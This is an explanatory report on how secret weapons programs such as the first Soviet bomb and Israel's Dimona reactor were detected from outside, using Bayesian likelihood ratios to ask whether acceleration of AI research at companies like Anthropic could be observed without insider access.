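# What exposed secret weapons programs, and whether AI acceleration can be seen from outside

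## Signatures, evidence and AI acceleration explained

Some secret weapons programs were exposed by physical traces that reached outsiders. In September 1949 a filter on an American weather aircraft caught radioactive debris, and within weeks US officials had concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, as Burr (2009) recounts from declassified documents. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also leave large physical traces, because anyone can photograph the data centers that house the computer chips they use. But their research could double in speed without any new buildings. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate made in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its Claude models at well-specified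 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether anyone could have found the same thing from the street or from orbit depends on what kind of evidence physical traces supply.

### What a signature can answer

A signature is an effect of an activity that outsiders can detect without the cooperation of the people carrying it out. Examples include airborne debris, an excavation visible in an aerial photograph, and an unusual order that a supplier remembers. METR's estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is not a signature, because it relies on access that Anthropic granted, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. Such access may well produce better evidence than any photograph.

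The word "signature" is common in arms control. *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a US National Academies report, describes monitoring techniques as tools for detecting the "signatures and observables" of nuclear proliferation. Those techniques include monitoring that governments carry out together. The definition above is narrower because the question here is what people can learn without being given access.

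A signature may show three different things: that an activity exists, what it is for, and how far it has gone or how fast it is going. These are easy to confuse because in the famous cases the news was simply that a program existed.

A search for a secret weapons program can miss it by looking for the wrong thing. Iraq built calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, because the know-how was available, not because they were efficient or economical. The National Academies use the case to warn analysts against assuming that another country will take the route the United States would take. They also expect newer routes to a weapon to cause trouble, because their signatures are not yet known and they may be too small in scale for present instruments to detect.

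Purpose is often harder to determine from outside. Much equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both weapons and civilian uses, and a photograph may not show which use its owner intends. Even equipment that is clearly a weapon can pose a similar problem. China has short- and intermediate-range missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the National Academies note that outside observers cannot necessarily tell which one a missile carries.

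A trace shows the pace of work only if it changes when the pace changes. Smoke that thickens as a factory produces more shows pace, but the chimney doesn't, because it looks the same at any rate of production. This matters for AI because the existence and purpose of the leading companies' work are hardly in doubt, since they announce that they build AI models and then sell them. Nearly all that outsiders still want to know is how fast the work is going.

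### How much an observation should change a belief

Some traces are worth far more than others, and the likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is how much more probable an observation is if the suspected activity exists than if it does not. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, set out the rule that analysts tried in a research program the agency sponsored:

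revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new observation. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops deploy to a border area. If an analyst judges the deployment twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds of war double.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the odds that a secret program exists stand at 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Now comes an observation that would turn up in 90% of cases where there is such a program and in 0.09% of cases where there is none. Its likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.09, or 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%. Replace it with an observation that would turn up in 99% of cases with a program and in 90% of cases without one. The ratio is 1.1, the odds become 1.1 to 9, and the probability creeps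 from 10% to about 11%. (The weak observation is actually the more reliable companion of a program. It is weak because it turns up nearly as often without one.)

Finding nothing also has a likelihood ratio. In the same invented case, the strong trace would be missing in 10% of cases with a program and in 99.91% of cases without one, a ratio of about 0.1. An outsider who finds nothing should therefore lower the probability of a program from 10% to about 1%. But if programs left the trace only 5% of the time, and innocent causes produced it in 0.005% of cases, finding it would still have a ratio of 1,000, while not finding it would lower the probability only from 10% to about 9.5%. A trace can therefore be strong evidence of a program even if its absence is almost no evidence against one. Anyone reassured by seeing no outward sign of faster AI research is assuming that faster research would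 usually produce one.

Zlotnick described one way a ratio can end up near 1. A big power threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops toward the border. "No invasion" could mean that the big power is applying heavy pressure short of war or that it is doing nothing out of the ordinary. By the time the troops move, earlier threats and alerts have all but ruled out the second possibility, so the analyst is comparing an invasion with a pressure campaign. Either would bring troops to the border, so the ratio falls to about 1 to 1 and the report of troop movements changes the analyst's estimate very little, even though the movements look like strong evidence in hindsight if an invasion follows.

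The same reasoning applies to data centers. A new data center may be only weak evidence of AI acceleration, because a company without it might put up much the same building to meet customer demand. The building would count for more if the alternative were a stagnant company, but hardly anyone thinks the leading companies are stagnant.

Weak observations also add up slowly. It takes 73 observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to match one with a ratio of 1,000, and that assumes the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the program exists, seeing one doesn't make the next more likely. Ten new data centers built to meet the same rise in demand are closer to one observation than to ten.

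Zlotnick raised two further difficulties that also apply to detecting AI acceleration. First, evidence ages, because a hypothesis about current Soviet policy is not quite the same in February as it was in January. The current speed of a fast-changing company is at least as hard to pin down. Second, an analyst has to judge whether a report is accurate, as well as what it would mean if it were. Zlotnick worried that the analyst's existing opinion influences the judgment of accuracy, so that people who doubt the hypothesis also doubt the witnesses who could have corrected them.

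### Compute, algorithmic progress and AI acceleration

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers. Training a model means having computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model does well at some task, such as predicting text. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the company's own work. Both use compute, which can mean either the computing capacity of AI chips or the number of operations used for a task. Research compute is the share of a company's compute that goes to experiments and training instead of serving customers. A company can change that share without building anything, by moving chips from one use to the other.

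More compute generally gives a more capable model. Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, is improvement in methods or data that lets the same compute yield a more capable model, or less compute yield an equally capable one. The name may mislead, because according to an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, much of the gain may come from better data, and less from new algorithms than people had supposed. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress.

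In another invented example, a company's physical compute quadruples in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. If algorithmic progress ran at double the pace, the company would make two years' worth of gains in one. Its methods would become nine times as efficient, and its effective compute would grow 36-fold. An observer counting chips would get the same figure in both cases, because physical compute would still only quadruple.

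The real rate is poorly known. The essay's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2× and 50×. For pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, the error bars on existing estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. A gain of 2× is one doubling and a gain of 50× is between five and six, so the plausible range covers more than a fivefold difference in pace. A doubling of the pace would fit well within that range. Outsiders might therefore miss it, though they could still notice the rise if their errors stayed the same from year to year, even if they got the level badly wrong.

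AI acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing part of the research. Identifying it requires showing both that the pace has risen and that AI is the reason. Chan and Huamani report that METR treated these as separate questions at Anthropic, and an outsider has to do the same. A company might speed up because it hired better people or bought better data, which would not be AI acceleration. The outsider's task is harder still because the AI doing the research may be an internal model, one the company uses but has not released.

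### The argument in four premises

The hope that outsiders would notice AI acceleration can draw on the record of weapons programs. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. A large secret program must do something physical.
2. Outsiders can collect the trace.
3. The trace reveals purpose and progress, not mere existence.
4. AI acceleration is like weapons programs in these respects.

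This arrangement of the argument is this report's own and does not appear in the works named above. If all four premises hold, outsiders would be able to detect a sharp speedup in a company's research.

The premise about physical activity is the easiest to grant, since AI research runs on chips that draw power and give off heat. There is something to see, but the company would be running many of those chips even without acceleration, which lowers the likelihood ratio and makes the activity weaker evidence of acceleration.

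Collection needs more care because the known cases include only programs that somebody exposed. Without the programs that stayed hidden, even a long list of successes cannot show how often outsiders fail.

The third premise requires a trace to measure an activity as well as reveal it. An observation's likelihood ratio depends on the question it is used to answer. A photograph of a vast new data center might be overwhelming evidence that a company is buying chips, fair evidence that it plans to train larger models, and almost no evidence that its researchers now get twice as much out of each experiment.

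The comparison with AI could fail even if history supported every earlier step of the argument. Weapons programs have generally had to make new material objects, ending with a device to test. Even for weapons, the physical step may be shrinking. The National Academies observe that a country might skip a nuclear test and rely on simple known designs, computer simulation or stolen information. Faster AI research might produce nothing new except better software. However, the definition of a signature is not limited to buildings and debris. A company that sells its models has to show them to customers, so if its research has sped up, some of the gain may be visible in those models.

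## Air sampling and the first Soviet test, 1949

An atomic bomb exploded in the open air sends radioactive debris across borders, and the country testing it can't prevent this. Detecting that debris thousands of miles away is difficult. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in northeastern Kazakhstan. The United States had been looking for such debris routinely for only a few months, and some of its best physicists had doubted that the effort would work.

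### Getting anyone to look

Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker, joined the new Atomic Energy Commission in 1947. Within a week, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), he asked James Forrestal, soon to be the first Secretary of Defense, whether the military had any way to detect a distant Soviet test. It had none. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed its weapons laboratory, both thought the Soviets were still a decade from a bomb, so the lack of urgency is understandable.

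The technical case looked weak too. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes three methods, which were detecting the shock through the ground, detecting the sound of the blast, and collecting debris from the air. Oppenheimer expected the debris of a high explosion to be too fine and too sparse to catch at long range, and he dismissed the plan as "nonsense". Then Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, spent most of a night on the calculation. He concluded that vaporized bomb material would condense into particles as it cooled, and that these might be large enough to collect.

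The Air Force tried all three methods in the spring of 1948, during the American "Sandstone" bomb tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The ground and sound measurements were disappointing, but filters caught usable debris thousands of miles away, including tiny metal spheres of the kind Henriques had predicted. Doyle Northrup had been technical director of the detection program. In 1966, he and Rock wrote in the CIA's classified journal that weather observations during the trials also showed where over the Pacific an aircraft could intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union.

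General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, had assigned the job to the Air Force in September 1947, but his order came with no money or priority. By August 1948 a new Air Force office, AFOAT-1, was responsible for the work, and it asked for $30 million for its first year of research and development. A Defense Department committee under Oppenheimer would support only debris sampling and a study of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. The $30 million fell to $12 million and then to $6 million.

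AFOAT-1 nevertheless had an interim network running by the spring of 1949. Northrup and Rock note that this was about two years before the earliest date anyone expected a Soviet test. If officials had timed the network for 1953, the year intelligence analysts thought most likely, the United States would have had no filters in the air in September 1949 to collect the bomb's debris.

### Alert 112

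The network relied on WB-29s, bombers that the Air Force had converted for weather reconnaissance. Each carried a sheet of filter paper in a sampler outside the aircraft. Every three hours the crew had to depressurize the plane and put in a new sheet, without knowing what the paper was for. After landing, technicians measured the paper's radioactivity in counts per minute, the number of radiation particles the instrument registered each minute.

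Any reading above a set level triggered an alert. On August 1, 1949, AFOAT-1 cut that level from 100 counts per minute to 50, based on experience. By the end of the month, the system had raised 111 alerts, all caused by volcanoes, earthquakes or ordinary fluctuations in natural radioactivity. Some aircraft had caused confusion by returning "hot" from every flight because they had been contaminated at Eniwetok.

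On September 3 a WB-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute, and a second gave 153. Under the old threshold, the first filter would have passed as background, though the second would still have raised an alert. A reading over the threshold therefore meant little by itself. Alerts were meant to be frequent, and AFOAT-1 used them to decide which filters warranted more demanding chemical analysis.

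The second filter took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in California. Meanwhile, the Alaska station kept measuring how fast the first filter's radioactivity faded. As the results reached Washington over the Labor Day weekend, the staff became increasingly sure that they were seeing fresh fission products. They still had a classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing that gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

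AFOAT-1 sent up more planes to find out whether the first aircraft had met the front of a radioactive cloud or its tail. A filter exposed two days after the first measured 20 times the alert level, according to Invention & Technology. Between September 3 and 16 the Air Force flew 92 special flights over an area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which read above 1,000 counts per minute.

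When the cloud headed for Britain, Washington warned the British government, and British aircraft then collected debris north of Scotland. Burr notes that the next routine British sampling flight was not due until September 14 and that, without the warning, the British might have missed important evidence.

### Dating and locating the explosion

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves two lighter nuclei, usually of unequal size. Nuclei split in different ways, so a large number of them produces a characteristic mixture of isotopes, which are varieties of an element that differ in mass. Many of these isotopes are radioactive and short-lived. Molybdenum-99, for example, has a half-life of 2.75 days (half of any quantity decays in that time), and barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days. Any of these short-lived isotopes present when the Earth formed decayed long ago. Natural radioactivity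 in the air comes mostly from other sources, such as radon seeping out of rock. Uranium in the ground occasionally splits by itself, but far too rarely to leave a detectable amount of these isotopes on a filter over the north Pacific. Anyone who finds this mixture in the air can therefore conclude that a great many nuclei have split within the past few weeks.

That could still mean a reactor accident. A bomb makes all its fission products in an instant, but a reactor makes them over weeks or months, so the short-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form while the longer-lived ones build up. Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters, separated several isotopes and calculated when each would have formed. Only an explosion would give all of them the same date of formation.

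The method depends on ratios. Suppose that an explosion creates two isotopes in a known ratio R₀, and that t days later a chemist finds the ratio R in the debris. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the isotopes' decay rates (0.693 divided by the half-life), then:

R = R₀ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t), and so t = ln(R₀ / R) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)

The ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 halves roughly every three and a half days, because their decay rates differ by about 0.198 per day. If the ratio has fallen to 14% of its starting value, the explosion happened about ten days ago. The chemist doesn't need to know how much of the cloud the filter caught, because a larger sample contains more of both isotopes in the same proportion. A 10% error in the measured ratio moves the date by about half a day.

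Tracerlab determined the starting ratios from material irradiated at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but it still lacked a calibration for neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Los Alamos irradiated the material needed over the weekend of September 10 and delivered it on Monday. With that measurement, AFOAT-1 could conclude that the Soviet device had contained ordinary uranium as well as plutonium. It inferred a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, essentially the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

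According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on August 29, which was off by an hour. Some of that accuracy was probably luck. The AFOAT-1 report that Burr summarizes gave a range of August 27 to 30, and Los Alamos, analyzing a separate sample, said only that the fission products were probably no more than a month old.

Meteorologists traced the winds backward from the points where aircraft had met the cloud to the days when the isotopes must have formed. This put the source over Asia, somewhere between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a range covering nearly the whole width of the Soviet Union. A much better fix came later from acoustic work, which Oppenheimer's committee had thought too unpromising to pursue further. Nobody found a sound signal at first, but a closer look at the records revealed faint ones at two stations. Northrup and Rock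 write that these established the site as Semipalatinsk and the yield as about 20 kilotons. In an earlier collection, however, Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, reports that AFOAT-1 had ranked Semipalatinsk as one of the less probable areas, so the fix may have been less decisive than the insiders remembered.

### Rainwater and the expert panel

The Naval Research Laboratory looked for debris that rain had washed out of the air. In April 1949 it secretly began collecting rainwater at Kodiak, Alaska, and in Washington, D.C. The Kodiak station had an aluminum roof that drained into a tank. If a cloud passed over in dry weather, the staff were to scrub the roof and keep the wash water. The September rain also contained fission products.

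The rain and the filters sampled the same cloud, so they were not independent signs of a bomb, but the rain was a useful check because the two methods were open to different mistakes. A contaminated aircraft could ruin a filter without affecting rainwater collected from a roof on Kodiak Island. The Navy also used different chemists. Burr considers the rainwater results critically important in forming the scientific consensus. Later the laboratory extracted plutonium from the Kodiak water, and its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion instead of a reactor accident.

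On September 9, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter had told President Harry Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the north Pacific. His memo listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first of several hypotheses, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Vannevar Bush, who had headed American military research during the war, chaired a panel to settle the matter. Its members, who included Oppenheimer, heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. They found none of the alternative explanations technically likely, and reported on September 20 that they believed a bomb had exploded. The likelihood ratio favored a bomb because a cloud of fission products that had all formed at the same time was roughly what a bomb would produce, and hardly anything else could have produced it.

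The program almost lost its funding during those same two weeks. A study panel set up in the spring had just recommended cutting the year's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By September 16 the Defense Department's Research and Development Board had approved the cut and ordered a halt to further spending. AFOAT-1 explained to the board's chairman what it was working on, and he reversed the order.

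On September 23 officials met to discuss the wording and timing of a presidential announcement, and some wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. The discussion ended when they learned by telephone that a rumor of the test was about to reach the public. Truman announced that day, without saying how he knew, that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks".

### What the filters missed

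The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a complex in the Urals now called Mayak. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and its separation plant produced a first batch of plutonium concentrate in February 1949, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. The reactor had therefore been running for more than a year before any American air filter caught evidence of a bomb.

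During that year analysts had to estimate Soviet progress in other ways, and they did it badly. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated July 1, gave the official American view that summer. It put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. If the Soviets were using only reactors that ran on heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), the earliest date was mid-1951. The Soviets tested their first bomb eight weeks after the report was dated.

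A State Department memorandum attached to the estimate explains some of the reasoning. The committee had definite proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale. A reactor can use graphite instead, but analysts had not picked up even a low-grade rumor that the Soviets were making or buying graphite pure enough. The memorandum still warned that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The bomb came from this graphite route, using the reactor at Mayak, while analysts had detected only the slower heavy water route.

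More analysis had not improved the forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from October 1946, when the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 analysts considered mid-1953 most probable, a more precise but less accurate forecast. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets were short of good uranium ore, and they measured Soviet progress against the American timetable. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) states that projecting the program forward still meant relying on American, British and Canadian experience. One CIA office repeated the mid-1953 date on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the explosion.

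In October the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) inferred from the test that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948 to supply the plutonium. That date was only about four months too late, but the CIA could not have made this inference before the test.

Kim Philby, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, told Moscow in 1949 what AFOAT-1 could do. The Soviets still could not hide tests in the atmosphere, and the Americans detected the next one in 1951. Airborne detection remained central until the superpowers moved their tests underground after the 1963 test ban treaty.

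### Krypton-85 and the rate of production

After 1949 the Americans wanted to know how many bombs the Soviets could build, which depended heavily on how much plutonium they were producing. American analysts tried to estimate that figure from air samples, because the Soviets guarded it closely. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a former chief engineer at the Mayak plant who recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that staff prepared the documents in single copies.

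They did it with krypton-85, a radioactive gas. Fission creates it inside reactor fuel, where most of it stays until the fuel is reprocessed, meaning chopped up and dissolved to extract the plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not hold it and rain does not wash it out. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) cites figures for routine operation in which all the krypton-85 in the fuel escapes, compared with 8% of the iodine-129 and less than a ten-millionth of the plutonium. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.8 years, long enough for it to build up in the atmosphere. *The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950* (Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues, 1997) reports that the long-lived radioactivity of a liter of krypton from the air rose from under 5 disintegrations per minute in the mid-1940s to around 100 by the end of the decade.

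This gas came closer to measuring the pace of a weapons program than the bomb debris did, because every kilogram of plutonium extracted from a given kind of fuel releases a roughly known amount of it. If a plant doubles its output, its krypton doubles as well. The calculation is a piece of bookkeeping:

unknown plutonium per year = (yearly rise in krypton-85 + yearly decay − known releases) ÷ krypton-85 released per kilogram

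The weakness of this method is that it subtracts one large quantity from another, so small errors in either become a large error in the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the atmosphere holds 100 units of krypton-85 in January and 120 in December, and that about 7 units decay in between. Reprocessing plants must have released 27 units. If American plants account for 20 of them, 7 are left for the Soviets. Now suppose the December measurement is 2% too low. The real Soviet share is then between 9 and 10 units, about a third more than the estimate.

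Analysts also had to know what other countries were releasing. Burr describes a secret AFOAT-1 memorandum of March 1951 on this problem. The Americans could exchange figures with Britain and Canada, but France was starting its own program. The same year, a Defense Department panel complained that it did not know how krypton-85 was distributed through the atmosphere. The distribution matters because a few samples have to represent the whole atmosphere, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres.

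The last step, dividing by the krypton released per kilogram of plutonium, requires a guess about the fuel. Schoeppner gives about 17 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram for lightly used fuel from a heavy-water reactor making weapons plutonium, and at least 32 for lightly used fuel from an ordinary power reactor. An analyst who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of nearly two. Krypton also decays while the fuel is in storage, which adds another error. The escaping gas shows only when somebody dissolved the fuel, which may be years after the reactor made the plutonium.

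The United States and Britain still put great effort into the method. In 1949 they deliberately released krypton-85 at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, to calibrate their instruments. Later, British Canberra bombers flew secretly over the Soviet Union to collect bottles of high-altitude air, and American U-2s made similar flights under the cover of weather research. By the 1960s the Air Force had refrigerator-sized samplers that it could install in American embassies, with or without the host government's approval. The accuracy of the resulting estimates is hard to judge because the CIA was still withholding its early figures for the Soviet stockpile when Burr wrote. The principle was sound enough for independent American scientists to use in the 1980s. They estimated all the plutonium the Soviets had ever separated by taking published krypton measurements, subtracting the known American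 share and correcting for decay.

Krypton-85 worked as a measure of output partly because so few countries were reprocessing. Civilian plants have since released so much of it that a small new source soon becomes hard to distinguish from the background. Schoeppner concludes that monitors a few tens of kilometers downwind of a plant can help confirm that it has shut down, but that shifting winds and irregular releases make them unsuitable for measuring its output. A government could also try to trap the gas. Engineers have captured 99% or more of it in trials, although Schoeppner knows of no reprocessing plant that does so routinely.

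## Overhead imagery and the reactor at Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, a town in the Negev desert, in early 1958. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960), a news agency dispatch, reported that anyone on the road could see the construction and that buses full of workers left the city of Beersheba for the site every morning. Even so, American intelligence agencies did not formally conclude that it was a reactor until December 1960. American scientists visited repeatedly during the 1960s but did not find the underground plant there that Israel needed to make bombs.

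*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the project to 1955, when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of how Israel could acquire the means to make nuclear explosives. Shimon Peres, a young defense official, secured French help in an agreement signed in October 1957. France helped with the reactor and with the separation plant that would extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

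Israel hid the project mainly from the United States, which might have pressed France to cancel the deal or to insist on safeguards, meaning inspections to check that a reactor is used for peaceful purposes. An American company was also building Israel a small research reactor at Soreq under a US aid program, and Israel could talk freely about that one as a decoy.

### What reached American officials, 1958–1960

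The earliest photographs may date from 1958. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that a U-2 spy plane photographed the excavations early or midway through that year and that the center judged the site "probably" nuclear. In this account, the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, but neither reacted. Strauss had pushed for air sampling a decade earlier and by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Cohen and Burr caution that the story rests on participants' recollections and still needs support from government records.

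The written record starts at about the same time. In March 1958 the State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv to report on all of Israel's nuclear work, and mentioned a newspaper story about French cooperation. In April Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told an embassy official that the two countries only exchanged information. He also mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor" within two or two and a half years. American analysts assumed that he meant the reactor at Soreq.

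A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium and is good at making plutonium. In 1956 Israel asked the United States for such a reactor and ten tons of heavy water, but gave up when the Americans demanded strict safeguards. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water that Britain had earlier bought from Norway and no longer needed. The shipment went straight from Britain to Israel. Norwegian diplomats told a visiting American atomic official about the sale that June, but not how much heavy water it involved. The American embassy in Oslo sent a memorandum to Washington, where it stayed at the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission until senior officials saw it in December 1960.

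Meanwhile, Americans in Israel kept noticing the construction and asking about it. Williams, who had just left the post of deputy head of the Tel Aviv embassy, listed the answers they got in *A Catalogue of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (1961). In about October 1959, an Israeli official told an American aid director that the site was a military installation and suggested that the embassy's military attaché ask the army about it. Williams considered this the most honest answer anyone received, but the aid director apparently forgot it. In August and September 1960, an Israeli liaison officer told American attachés that the site was a metallurgical research installation. The naval attaché had heard that there was a reactor southwest of Beersheba, though Dimona is to the southeast. He found a town called Beit Eshel on the map and wrote to ask if he could visit the reactor there. The Israelis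 replied, truthfully, that Beit Eshel had no reactor.

The best-known answer came from Addy Cohen, a finance official who escorted the American ambassador on a helicopter flight in September 1960. Asked about the big construction site, he said it was a textile plant. He told Cohen and Burr in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot. Older records cast doubt on whether this is the whole story. Williams describes a finance official, probably the same man, giving the same answer on a flight in May, and in December 1960 Addy Cohen said, "that was our story at the time".

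Gossip between businessmen finally drew Washington's attention to Dimona. In late July 1960 an employee of the company that had installed the Soreq reactor told American diplomats that, according to the head of an Israeli petroleum company, French personnel had been building a power reactor near Beersheba for about two years, with an electrical output of about 60 megawatts. His account is the earliest explicit reference to Dimona in the American documents released so far. The message took several weeks to reach the nuclear specialists in Washington. In October the State Department forwarded a list of the CIA's technical questions to the embassies, with "routine" priority.

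American and British military attachés photographed the site from the ground. Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* dates one American picture to August 1960 and another picture of the site to November. In Paris, an official of the French atomic energy commission denied that the commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. Cohen and Burr point out that this denial was not strictly a lie, because the Dimona reactor was not designed to generate electricity.

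Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, supplied much of the information missing from the photographs. He visited Israel that November as a guest of its atomic energy commission. His hosts were obviously under orders to be careful, but one person embarrassed his guide by mentioning that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg also noticed that Israel was training many more nuclear specialists than its announced projects needed. On December 1, he told American officials that Israel was building a large secret reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons.

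A week later, on December 8, the intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers. In it, they stated as fact that Israel was building a reactor complex near Beersheba, and judged that producing plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the work. The director of central intelligence passed an attaché's photographs around the National Security Council the same day.

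### What the photographs could settle

Analysts looking at a suspected reactor site start with the excavation, because heavy equipment needs deep foundations. An excavation alone is weak evidence, since many industrial plants need one too. A large dome is much stronger evidence, because it is typically a containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident, and few other industrial buildings look like it. The cooling system may show what type of reactor is inside. A reactor cooled by a single pass of air needs a tall stack to blow the air out, but one that circulates the same coolant in a closed loop doesn't. Power lines give some idea of the scale of the project, and fences show how much the owner wants to keep people out.

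If Brugioni remembered correctly, only excavations were visible at Dimona in 1958. Photographs from the last months of 1960 clearly showed the dome, which ruled out a textile plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), an intelligence report dated December 9, describes two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart. One contained the domed building, at an early stage. The other was much further along and included a tall, unfinished cylinder that the analysts called "the critical item". If the cylinder was an exhaust stack, Israel was probably close to finishing an air-cooled reactor for producing plutonium, and the dome was for a later reactor. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was under the dome and further from completion.

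The analysts could not tell which it was, so they listed four possible reactors:

| Possible reactor | Heat output | Earliest operation | Plutonium per year | Possible first nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, air-cooled, for plutonium | 100 MW | Mid-1961 | 30 kg | Late 1962 |
| Heavy water, for power and plutonium | 100 MW | Mid-1962 to mid-1963 | 30 kg | 1963–1964 |
| Graphite, gas-cooled, for power and plutonium | 200–300 MW | 1963 | 60–90 kg | Late 1963 |
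| Heavy water, for research | 15 MW | Mid-1962 | 4 kg | 1965 |

The highest figure for plutonium is more than 20 times the lowest. The analysts thought the 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor was most likely, but they did not rule out either of the graphite reactors. They thought any research reactor would probably be in addition to one of the other three.

The pictures helped a little in judging the reactor's purpose, because the power lines looked too extensive for a small research reactor and the dome looked too large. But the analysts' case for weapons depended heavily on the secrecy surrounding the project. The secrecy had a likelihood ratio above 1, because a government is less likely to lie about an ordinary research reactor. It was weaker evidence than it looked, however, if Israel had another reason for it. That December, Ben-Gurion told the American ambassador that the project was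 secret because foreign suppliers feared an Arab boycott if they were named.

The heavy water was ambiguous too. It fitted a heavy-water reactor better than a graphite one, but the analysts calculated that even the small research reactor would use about 20 tons. The purchase therefore helped them identify the type of reactor, but was much less help in determining its purpose. Other purchases raise the same difficulty. Gomberg's conversations, the reports of French aid and Israel's earlier refusal of strict safeguards made weapons the more likely explanation. The photograph had established that the reactor existed, but finding out what it was for required looking at documents and purchases, and talking to people.

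Forecasts of progress were also inaccurate. According to State Department records of a later inspection, the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on December 26, 1963, at least six months after the dates analysts had favored. The December 8 estimate predicted weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. Israel began producing it by 1966, so the forecast was some two years too early, even though analysts had pictures of the site. Their forecasts of the Soviet bomb, made without such pictures, had given dates that were years too late.

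Later security measures were no easier to interpret. By January 1965 the site had perimeter lights and an electric fence, which the Israelis explained as a response to sabotage around an unrelated water project. A year later it had two military posts and triple fences, one of them carrying a lethal voltage. Israel might well have wanted this protection for a weapons plant, but it might also have wanted it for a research reactor, because Egypt's president had spoken publicly of destroying Israel's nuclear capability.

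### Why it took so long

On December 13, 1960, the US Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, asked for an investigation of why the agencies had not recognized the Dimona project sooner. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's draft *Postmortem* (1961) attributed the failure to poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence. It found that by April 1958 some parts of the intelligence community had information that could have alerted them to Israel's intentions. If the atomic specialists had interpreted the available reports properly, the United States might have understood the project at least a year earlier.

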